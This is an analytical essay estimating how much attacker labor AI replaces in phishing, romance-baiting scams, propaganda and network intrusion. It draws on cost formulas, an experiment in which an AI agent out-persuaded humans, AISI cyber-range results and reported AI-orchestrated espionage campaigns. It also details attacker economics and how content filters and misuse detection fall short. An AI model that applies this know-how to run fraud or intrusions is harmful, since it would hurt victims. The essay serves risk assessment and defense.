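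Lukošiūtė and Swanda put cost and scaling under frequency, so the crew's extra attempts could enter the assessment there. But they define frequency as how often attackers use an AI capability within attacks, not how many attacks there are. If every phishing crew already uses AI, frequency cannot rise, even if the crews send ten times as many emails.

They don't always require novelty. They warn that attackers may find it relatively easy to automate the later stages of ransomware attacks, in which intruders already inside a network lock its files and demand payment. This automation would save a lot of labor and let gangs expand their operations, and they say a freely available tool that did it would raise the risk considerably. They also ask researchers to report economic measures alongside test scores. Swanda later co-authored *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI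 Misuse*, which estimates the number of attempts separately from their success.

### The same tool in the hands of a novice and an expert

The crew's model would be capability uplift for a novice but labor replacement for the crew, because they start from different baselines. In the formula, it would raise the novice's success rate from about zero to 1 in 200, which a trial could in principle detect, but it leaves the crew's rate unchanged.

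Completion rates also have a ceiling, which makes them a poor measure of what experts gain. A professional who already finishes 95 percent of tasks can improve by at most 5 percentage points, however many hours a model saves, while a novice who finishes 10 percent can improve by up to 90. Researchers who score only completion will therefore tend to find that AI does little for skilled people, even if it halves their working time.

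The choice of measure can even change which teams seem to benefit most from AI. In the hacking contest that Help Net Security covered, lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage from AI in the share of challenges solved. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on the number of tasks completed in the same contest, where 120 of 1,078 teams worked with AI agents. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time across all participants, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the training company Hack The Box both organized the contest and analyzed the results, and the two articles may divide teams by skill in different ways.

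The phishing experiment illustrates this more clearly because the same AI emails can be compared with two baselines. Heiding and colleagues also sent one group an ordinary scam email, which 12 percent of recipients clicked, compared with 54 percent for the AI tool's emails. The tool therefore adds 42 percentage points for an attacker who could manage only the ordinary email. An attacker who could already write like the experts gets no more clicks by using it, but may save half an hour per target.

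In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", an increase in the scale and speed of attacks. They judged that models at the time mainly offered attackers speed and scale, and they argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is a steep fall in the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that used to require a lot of it. Yet the main test result they report is that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, which doesn't measure how much less time, money or skill any stage required.

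### Harms that need one success and harms that add up

For some attacks, the usual method of comparing completion rates with AI against those with internet search is appropriate. A group that wants to start a single epidemic would spend months on the work if it expected to succeed, and would gain little from being able to do it ten times. The main uncertainty is whether the group can do it at all, so researchers are right to measure whether AI helps people succeed where they would otherwise fail.

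Saved labor can still matter here if it lets the group try more often. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries, each with probability *p*, is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try has a 2 percent chance of success, ten tries give the group about an 18 percent chance of at least one success. A trial that allowed only one try would miss this gain. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would partly capture it, because participants could try repeatedly and those who worked faster had time for more tries. For a harm that needs only one success, the share of participants who succeed by the deadline is close to the right measure, provided that real attackers have about as much time.

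The usual comparison also misses little when labor is not what holds attackers back. A panelist quoted by the Golden Gate Institute said that state attackers can already disrupt infrastructure at little cost, and that they mainly lack intelligence about their targets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes that AI will do little for the most advanced state operations, which depend on rare access and on staying hidden for a long time. Cheaper labor would not supply either.

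Fraud and phishing are different because each additional success adds about as much harm as the last. A single $5,000 loss is not a catastrophe, but automation raises the annual take of the crew in the worked example from $2.7 million to about $27 million. Its members already know how to commit the fraud, so a trial that tests whether AI makes it possible cannot detect the change. An assessor would need to know how many attempts the crew can make with the same money, and how many it actually makes.

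Ransomware has features of both kinds of harm. One successful attack can shut down a large organization, and gangs attack repeatedly. An assessor would therefore need to know how much AI raises each intrusion's chance of success and how many more intrusions the same gang can run with it.

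## How much of the work of fraud, phishing and propaganda can AI replace?

Fraud, phishing and propaganda all take large amounts of writing, which people already do for wages or under threat of violence. AI can probably do most of this writing. The available estimates suggest that a person who reviews a model's drafts spends roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths less time than someone who writes everything without AI, and that a fully automated tool needs almost no human time per message. Researchers know much less about the other work involved, such as maintaining fake accounts or getting a victim to hand over money.

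### The division of labor in a scam compound

Romance baiting is a fraud in which a scammer befriends or courts a victim online for weeks or months, then steers the victim toward a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run much of it from compounds in Southeast Asia, where traffickers supply many of the workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 to learn how the compounds organize the work. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held other positions, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The team also interviewed five scam victims.

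The fraud has three stages, which the paper calls Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, workers message strangers in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or skeptical. In the Line stage, they talk to the remaining targets every day in an invented persona until the targets trust them. Senior staff then take over for the Sinker stage. They get the victim to deposit money on a fake trading platform, display invented profits, sometimes allow a small withdrawal, and press for larger deposits. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic hand-offs of this kind.

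The team mapped who did what in one Myanmar division of about 300 staff, using insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and figures confirmed by personnel staff. About 260 people, or 87 percent of the staff, worked on Hook and Line. The other 40 or so managed the operation, took the scam victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology.

Gressel and colleagues consider the work of the 87 percent readily automatable because it consists of text conversations that follow scripts and playbooks. This is a judgment about what AI could do, based on the staffing of one division. The 87 percent is also a share of staff, and these 260 coerced workers may account for a smaller share of the syndicate's costs. If AI did take over both stages, the division could handle the same number of victims with about 40 people. It might not be able to handle more, because the number would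 be limited by how many victims the senior staff who take the money could deal with.

Syndicates had only begun to automate when the interviews ended. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward said they used ChatGPT every day. They pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, or had it polish their own drafts or translate them into languages they didn't speak. Fewer than 35 percent described trials of heavier automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported an AI agent that ran the whole Line stage. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) cites separate Reuters reporting that also found people in scam compounds being made to use language models.

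Insiders said the compounds had not automated more of the fraud mainly because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for API access to a model. Whether the compounds automate it therefore depends on whether a model can do the work for less than a captive worker costs.

### A week of conversation with an AI or a person

How much of this work AI can replace also depends on whether a model can do it well enough. Gressel and colleagues tested this for the Line stage. Volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and the surrounding software broke them into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, kept a summary of each day's conversation and restarted chats that had gone quiet. The human partners were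 recruited from a university and had six hours of training in the scammers' methods. Both kinds of partner followed a seven-day plan based on real playbooks.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46 percent of the 22 people who finished the study, and the human partners persuaded 18 percent. Volunteers also gave the agent higher scores for trust (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages.

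The percentages correspond to about ten people who complied with the agent and four who complied with the human. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and the result would depend on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the agent, a standard exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If one or more of them refused the agent, p is at least 0.07. The apps also differed: the humans recommended a puzzle game, while the agent recommended a productivity tool. Two days earlier, the agent's persona had claimed to be helping a friend improve that tool.

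The experiment's success rates suggest that AI is better than people at gaining a stranger's trust. This may not hold for real scammers, who have had months of practice and, according to the paper, may face violence if they fail. But AI only has to be about as good as people to replace their labor, and the experiment supports that weaker claim more firmly, at least for the short, friendly conversations it tested. The team did not record how many hours the human partners worked or what the agent cost to run, so the evidence on labor comes entirely from the interviews.

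The 46 percent measures how many volunteers complied with a request to install a free app, not how many people the agent could rob. The volunteers had reason to trust the request because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team. The study also required volunteers to keep talking, whereas many real targets stop replying in the first few days. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew before the end, and most participants came from a university. In a compound, senior staff would make the request for money, so for automation it matters more whether an agent can gain a victim's trust before handing them over. A week of chat gives some evidence that it can, though real scammers often spend months on this stage.

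### When a model costs less than a worker

The insiders' remark about cheap labor raises a question that Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, had already put into mathematical form. An influence operation is a covert propaganda campaign, often run through fake social media accounts. Musser compared two ways to produce its posts. Either people write every post, or a model writes drafts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each one. The model is the cheaper option when:

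(*w*/(α*L*) + *IC*) / *p* < *w*/*L*

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | A worker's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| *L* | Posts a worker writes per hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster a worker reviews a draft than writes a post | 2 to 10 |
| *IC* | Inference cost, the price of having the model write one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| *p* | Share of drafts that are usable | Any value from 0 to 1 |

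The right side is the cost of a post written by hand. On the left, *w*/(α*L*) is the reviewer's pay for checking one draft and *IC* is the cost of generating it with the model. Dividing by *p* spreads the cost of rejected drafts over the usable ones. The wages and output figures come mainly from press reports and job advertisements for Russian propaganda operations, including the Internet Research Agency. The range for α comes from studies of programmers using AI, because nobody had measured how quickly propagandists review drafts.

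This example uses values near the middle of each range: an hourly wage of $5.47, 15 handwritten posts an hour, reviewing six times as fast as writing, and one cent to generate each draft. A post written by hand costs $5.47 ÷ 15, or about 36 cents. Reviewing a draft costs about 6 cents, so generating and reviewing one costs about 7 cents. If three-quarters of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 7 ÷ 0.75, or about 9.4 cents, which is 74 percent less than a post written by hand.

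Rearranging the inequality gives the share of usable drafts above which the model saves money:

*p* > 1/α + *IC* × *L*/*w*

With the same middle values, this threshold is 19 percent. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from his ranges and found an average threshold of 25 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 51. The average is higher than 19 percent mainly because slow reviewers raise the threshold more than fast ones lower it. For a highly reliable model, he estimated savings of up to 70 percent. A campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million if 75 percent of drafts were usable, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

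Musser's model prices are out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4 then cost $60 per million tokens (fragments of words), and he assumed 40 tokens per post. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) quotes $30 per million output tokens for a later OpenAI model, which is now also dated. At that price, the cost of a 40-token post would fall to 0.12 cents. Current models vary in price, so the last row of the table sets a limit by assuming that the model is free.

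| Model's price per draft | Cost per usable post | Saving over a handwritten post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (near the middle of Musser's range) | 9.4 cents | 74% |
| 0.12 cents (40 tokens at $30 per million) | 8.3 cents | 77% |
| Free | 8.1 cents | 78% |

Cheaper models barely change the result, because the reviewer already accounted for 6 of the 7 cents. Averaged over Musser's ranges, the threshold falls from 25 to 21 percent at the newer price and to 20 percent if the model is free. A model that reasons at length before writing could cost more per draft than models did in 2023. If it used 1,000 tokens per post, each draft would cost 3 cents at the newer price.

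Removing the reviewer would save far more. An unreviewed post costs 0.12 cents, about 1/300 as much as one written by hand. Musser thought in 2023 that most campaigns would still want a person to check the drafts, except those meant only to distract readers, where the quality of each post hardly mattered. A propagandist's decision to drop the reviewer therefore depends on whether the model's mistakes have become rare or harmless enough to publish.

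The formula also helps explain why a scam compound might keep its workers. The term *IC* × *L*/*w* is small at the wages Musser used, but it grows as *w* approaches zero, and a syndicate that holds workers captive pays them roughly that. A long conversation also uses many more tokens than a single post, because the model has to process the earlier messages again before each reply. Under those conditions, the price of the model matters, and a fall in price could lead the syndicate to replace its workers.

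Musser counts a draft as usable only if it is good enough for the campaign, so a study that compared only the quality of posts would find no uplift here. In Musser's cost model, however, the same posts could cost about a third as much. The model covers only writing, and Musser acknowledges that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts, a limit that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues later pointed to.

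Developers can make more work for attackers by detecting misuse and closing accounts. Musser assumed that each closure adds between half an hour and two hours of work. If the attacker's only alternative was to write by hand, a developer would have to catch about 4 percent of outputs before a model that produces usable drafts 75 percent of the time was no longer worthwhile. Detecting less than about 0.1 percent would hardly affect the attacker's costs. An attacker with a good open model can avoid detection by the developer altogether.

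Detection may be especially hard for romance baiting, because most of the messages are friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated week-long conversations. The most sensitive filter flagged 18.8 percent of the conversations, always because it had misread an innocent message. Each conversation had 210 to 350 turns, so the filter flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of messages. Developers can also look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but the test did not cover this.

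### What a personalized phishing email costs

Musser had to estimate how fast people work with a model, but the spear-phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues supplies some measured times. Their AI tool got as many clicks as human experts, and doing its work by hand took about 34 minutes per target, 23 of them spent on research. A peer-reviewed version, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, reports the same click rates. The original paper also estimates what each method would earn:

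profit per hour = (payoff × click rate × conversion rate − cost of sending) ÷ hours per email − hourly wage

The payoff of $136 per successful fraud is an industry estimate. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that turn into money. Nobody had reliable figures for criminals, so the team used three rates from legitimate marketing (0.6, 2.35 and 7.9 percent). The table uses the middle one. The cost of sending includes a share of the price of a new web domain and, for the AI tool, about four cents in model fees.

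| | Human expert | AI tool alone | AI tool with human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 54.2% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Assumed minutes of work per email | 30 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Expected revenue per email | $1.73 | $1.72 | $1.79 |
| Profit per hour at the average US wage | −$31.10 | $65.70 | $7.40 |
| Profit per hour at the average Russian wage | −$2.00 | $94.80 | $36.50 |

The tool does not improve on an expert's click rate, but it takes a thirtieth of the time, which makes phishing profitable instead of loss-making at either wage. Human checks raise the click rate by about two percentage points, a difference too small for this study to distinguish from chance, and increase the time per email from one minute to 4.4. The paper's text gives 2.7 minutes instead of 4.4, but with either figure an attacker using the tool earns more per hour without the checks.

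The comparison favors AI less if the experts' time is divided among their recipients. The experts wrote one email and sent it to their whole group, yet the calculation counts 30 minutes for every recipient. Spread over 25 recipients, those 30 minutes come to 1.2 minutes each, and the experts would earn about $52 an hour at the US wage, not far behind the tool's $65.70. Heiding and his co-authors anticipate this objection and respond that one message would not suit a large and varied group. That is reasonable, since their own recipients were all students or others connected with universities, and an invitation to join a research project could appeal to most of them. The thirtyfold saving therefore applies when each target needs a separate message, because a human expert can already write one email for many targets who share an interest.

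The paper's headline claim, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, also needs careful interpretation. In its hourly estimates, the human expert makes a profit only with the highest conversion rate and the Russian wage. In that case, the expert makes $6.10 an hour and the AI tool makes $338.60. The profit ratio is so large partly because $6.10 is close to zero. The ratio of revenue per hour, about 30, is a better measure of the labor saved.

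An attacker first has to build the tool. The team estimates that building theirs took 260 hours, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage. With the phishing itself priced at the Russian wage, an attacker would recover that cost after about 2,900 targets at the highest conversion rate, 10,200 at the middle one and 54,100 at the lowest. Shorter development would reduce the number of targets needed in proportion. For a list of around 5,000 people, the team finds AI more profitable than human experts at every conversion rate.

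### Later phishing studies

Later experiments suggest that the 54 percent click rate is too high for most targets. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11 percent) clicked, and 4.5 percent of the emails succeeded. The emails used reusable templates without research on each recipient, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them cautious. The study shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not how much labor it replaces, because it had no human-written emails for comparison and did not record time or cost.

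Its 4.5 percent click rate is still useful for checking the earlier profit estimates. At that rate, with the middle conversion rate and everything else unchanged, the AI tool would bring in about $5.60 an hour before wages, barely more than the average Russian wage of $5.47. A human expert who spent 30 minutes on each email would bring in about 27 cents. AI would still save most of the labor, but the attacker would earn almost nothing from the saving. Estimates of labor saved are therefore more reliable than estimates of profit, which depend heavily on who receives the emails.

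In a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) started from email addresses, collected personal information about their owners and sent AI-written messages to 7,700 people. According to the security company Phishing Tackle, personalized messages got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each. The cost in the earlier experiment was similar, at four cents.

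Attackers used to research only valuable targets individually, such as finance directors, because it took so long. At three cents per person, they can afford to research everyone, so the saved labor leads to a higher click rate among people who used to get generic emails.

The value of that research depends on its accuracy. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working Americans phishing emails with four levels of detail, ranging from the name of their workplace to a coworker and a shared project. The odds that participants said they would click rose by 28 percent with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Participants knew that the emails were simulated and had supplied the details themselves, so the survey did not measure real clicks or an AI tool's ability to find correct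 information. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the AI tool found accurate and useful information for 88 percent of targets and profiled the wrong person in 4 percent of cases.

The cost of generating the text is now almost irrelevant. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* puts it at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, although its token counts for GPT-4 come to about 1.2 cents at the prices it quotes. Either figure is far less than the $3 that 34 minutes of work costs at the Russian wage.

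The profit estimates leave out the work that follows a click, which could matter much more. If each click led to ten minutes of human work, such as answering questions or moving money, a 54 percent click rate would add more than five minutes per email to both methods. The expert would then need about 35 minutes per email and the AI tool about 6, so the tool would save 82 percent of the labor instead of 97 percent. At the middle conversion rate, the tool would lose money at the US wage and earn about $10 an hour at the Russian one.

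## How much of the work of computer intrusion can AI replace?

In recent tests, AI agents carried out complete intrusions into small simulated networks for less than a professional would charge for a day's work. No security staff defended these networks, and neither the tests nor the reports of real attacks measure how many hours human attackers work with and without AI. The evidence therefore supports a large saving on the technical steps, but no firm figure for an entire intrusion.

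### Where the skilled time goes

An intrusion usually has four stages.

| Stage | What the intruder does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns what systems the target runs and which look weak |
| First access | Gets into one of them |
| Movement through the network | Reaches more machines and more powerful accounts |
| Theft or damage | Copies data, locks files or disrupts systems |

Irregular says specialists are scarce in three kinds of work: finding unknown flaws, turning a flaw into a working attack, and repeatedly probing a complex system. Attackers need these skills mostly for the second and third stages. In the company's tests, models have begun to solve such problems that recently required an expert, including one that involved forging digital signatures. Irregular concludes that these expert steps are becoming cheap. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells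 such evaluations, and it gives no hours or prices for any stage.

The hours matter because AI can't save more time than a step took in the first place. If a step accounts for a share *s* of the human hours and AI makes it *k* times faster, then:

share of hours remaining = 1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

Suppose AI makes the expert steps of an intrusion ten times faster. If those steps originally took 60 percent of the hours, 46 percent of the work remains, and if they took 20 percent, 82 percent remains. An attacker who could never hire an expert would still gain a great deal in the second case, but that gain is capability uplift rather than replaced labor.

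Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an investigation by the security company Kaspersky into intrusions at schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed an AI agent, which mapped the network in about five hours and later took less than an hour to reach more machines and copy a database. Its recorded activity totaled about six hours, spread over three or four days. Kaspersky's account shows AI taking over the later stages, but doesn't include how long people would have needed for them. The attackers also already knew something about the network when the agent started.

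### Task length in expert hours

Researchers can measure a model's ability in human working time by timing experts on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in expert time, that it completes with a chosen probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a probability of 80 percent. At that level, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's hacking tasks.

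AISI describes growth by a doubling time *d*, in months:

horizon after *m* months = horizon at the start × 2^(*m*/*d*)

In November 2025 it estimated *d* at 8 months, or 2.8-fold growth per year. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. Two later models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that two leading models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours.

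The direction is well supported, but the estimates for the newest models are rough. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so they can't be used to find the model's limit. AISI also restricts how much text each model can process per task, because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon.

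The tasks are separate puzzles, each with a known solution, but an intruder has to find the weaknesses in a network and exploit enough of them in sequence. A horizon of three hours therefore does not mean that an attacker saves three hours per attack.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test such a sequence. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3.

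These rates allow a rough estimate of human hours per success, including work on failed runs. The table assumes a person spends either one or five hours preparing and overseeing each run.

| Runs that succeed | One human hour per run | Five human hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 3.3 hours per success (83% saved) | 16.7 hours per success (17% saved) |
| 6 in 10 | 1.7 hours per success (92% saved) | 8.3 hours per success (58% saved) |

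The savings are relative to AISI's estimate of 20 hours. The less reliable version of the model saves little time if a person supervises it closely. The calculation may understate the savings, because a person could take over a run that stalled at step 22 instead of starting again. But the steps differ in length, so 22 of 32 steps may not be 69 percent of the work.

The table also leaves out any harm that a failed run does to the attacker. Failed runs did no harm on AISI's network, because nobody defended it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, but a real company might block the attacker's way in before the tenth attempt.

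### A better-protected network

AISI then spent five months building a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. AISI had expected that no model released that year would solve it. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

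| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median running time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

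An American penetration tester, who attacks clients' systems with their permission, earns roughly $60 an hour, so $168 pays for 2.8 hours of work. Even the 20 hours that AISI estimated for the easier network would cost $1,200, about seven times as much. A person is very unlikely to be able to break into Zero Energy in under three hours, so the model was almost certainly cheaper. The comparison doesn't show how many hours of work the model replaced, because the 20-hour estimate is for a different network.

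The test also left out much of what makes a real intrusion difficult. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into, so their success is weak evidence that they could gain initial access. The network was small and had no real users. Its computers ran automated protection, but nobody responded to alerts. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautions that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

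On the other hand, AISI thinks that more computing power, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so its results don't show how much labor they would save. It also tested the models with their safeguards switched off, while criminals may have to settle for weaker models that anyone can download. In its 2025 evaluations, AISI found that these downloadable models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured smaller gaps.

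### Agents against paid professionals

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of cost. The researchers had ten professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science network, which had real users and about 8,000 machines. They paid each professional $2,000 and counted up to ten hours of active work. They also built ARTEMIS, a system in which one model plans, others pursue separate leads at the same time, and another component checks their findings. They ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models, and scored the first ten hours of each run.

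The mixed version ranked second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that reflected both the severity of a vulnerability and the skill needed to find and exploit it. The GPT-5 version beat half of the professionals. The table gives the cost per finding, calculated from the paper's results with professionals' time valued at $60 an hour, close to the average US salary that the paper uses.

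| | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | Average professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $18 | $59 | $60 |
| Cost of ten hours | $182 | $590 | $600 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 11 | 11 | 7.1 |
| Valid ones | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Cost per valid one | $30 | $66 | $87 |
| Total score | 53 | 95 | 61 |

The widely quoted cost of $18 an hour is for the weaker version, and five of the 11 vulnerabilities it reported were invalid. The version that placed second cost about as much per hour as a professional, though it found more in that time. So in 2025 an attacker could choose between a cheap agent of middling ability and a very good one at roughly a professional's wage. AISI's later results suggest that attackers no longer face this tradeoff, since the better of the two Astra models was also cheaper to run.

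People have to check the system's reports because some findings are invalid. Ten hours of the GPT-5 version cost $418 less than ten hours of a professional's time. That difference would pay an expert for about seven hours, or 38 minutes to check each of its 11 reports, and longer checks would erase the saving. The system also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious vulnerability that eight of the ten professionals found. The researchers tested the GPT-5 version with hints on four missed vulnerabilities, and it found each one at least once. The model could do the technical work but often failed to identify where it was needed, which suggests that a skilled person could get a lot from it with occasional guidance.

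A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, and someone in the university's IT department watched the network. Adding one watcher at $60 an hour would raise the cost of even the cheap version to $78 an hour, more than a professional costs. But the watchers were there to prevent damage to a working university, and a criminal has less reason to worry about damage. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would normally have blocked, which helped both the agents and the professionals. With ten professionals and two ARTEMIS runs, the study is too small to establish whether ARTEMIS or the professionals are better, but the price difference between the cheap version and a professional is large enough to take seriously.

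### From model fees to the cost of a break-in

An attacker pays for more than the model:

cost per success = (model fees + human hours × wage) ÷ success rate + setup cost ÷ number of successes

Suppose each attempt by an AI agent costs $170 in model fees and takes one hour of human work at $60, for a total of $230. A professional working by hand at the same hourly rate would need 20 hours, or $1,200, so the agent costs about a fifth as much. If defenders stop nine in ten attempts by either, the cost per success rises to $2,300 for the agent and $12,000 for the professional, and the ratio stays the same.

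Active defenders therefore reduce the proportional saving only if they stop agents more often than they stop people. This may well happen, because an agent that tries many things quickly can set off more alarms. In this example, the agent would stop being cheaper if its success rate fell below about 19 percent of the professional's. No test described here measured both success rates against the same active defense, so the size of this effect is unknown.

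Setup is expensive for an attacker who builds the system alone, but the cost per success falls with use, as with the phishing tool. An attacker who downloads a finished system avoids most of the setup cost. Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS for defenders to use and argued that it added minimal risk because similar tools already existed and were easy to make.

### Espionage and crime with AI agents

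In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in at a handful of important decisions. The group relied mainly on existing hacking tools. Claude also made errors that slowed the attackers, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work, so people had to check what it reported. Outside security researchers doubted the estimate, partly because Anthropic released no technical evidence they could use to test it.

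Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't measure how much labor the agent saved. Suppose an intrusion used to take people 100 actions, and now takes 50 actions by people and 450 by an agent, many of which achieve nothing. The agent takes 90 percent of the actions, but people still do half as much work as before. We would have to know that the agent is about as efficient as people were to infer that they now do only a tenth as much.

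CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the closest recent case, a larger campaign by a group that the security company links to China. The group used ARTEX, a freely available program that lets a language model plan and carry out intrusions with several agents at once. In 11 days in October 2026, a single ARTEX control server directed attacks on more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. As in Anthropic's case, the techniques were familiar, and a person chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points. That person also gave the agents material from old leaks, which somebody had to collect first.

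A CrowdStrike executive quoted in The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026) said that a person typing by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is about 37 times as many, but if the agents needed ten commands for every one an expert would use, they would finish the work less than four times as fast. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 19 times what GPT-6.2 Astra used in a median run on Zero Energy. The models and targets were different, but the figure suggests a good deal of wasted effort. This waste costs attackers little if tokens are cheap. At ten cents per million, 1.4 billion tokens would cost $140.

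Some attackers pay even less. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that ARTEX users favor inexpensive Chinese models, and that Amazon found one operation using stolen access keys to run the models that searched for more keys. These attackers are more likely to be limited by people's time than by the cost of computing.

CrowdStrike does not report how many people ran the October campaign or for how long. If there were five, each working 12 hours a day, they put in 660 hours, or 3.3 hours per target. The hours per successful intrusion depend on which count of successes one accepts:

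| Measure of success | Organizations | Human hours for each, if five people ran the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's wider estimate, partly at moderate confidence | About 140 | 4.7 |
| Confirmed activity inside the network | 9 | 73 |

The true number of successes is probably well above nine, because investigators can confirm only the activity they can see. But the company sells protection against such attacks, and until it publishes the evidence for the other 130 or so, the lower figure for hours is hard to rely on.

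The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned in November that some intrusions using the AI hacking tool ARTEX had gone from the choice of a target to powerful access in under three hours, and that people with minimal technical expertise could use it to attack many targets at once. International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that the three-hour figure applies to the fastest cases, not the average. The figure is also elapsed time, so it doesn't show how much work the operator did. The operator might have been giving instructions throughout or attending to ten other intrusions.

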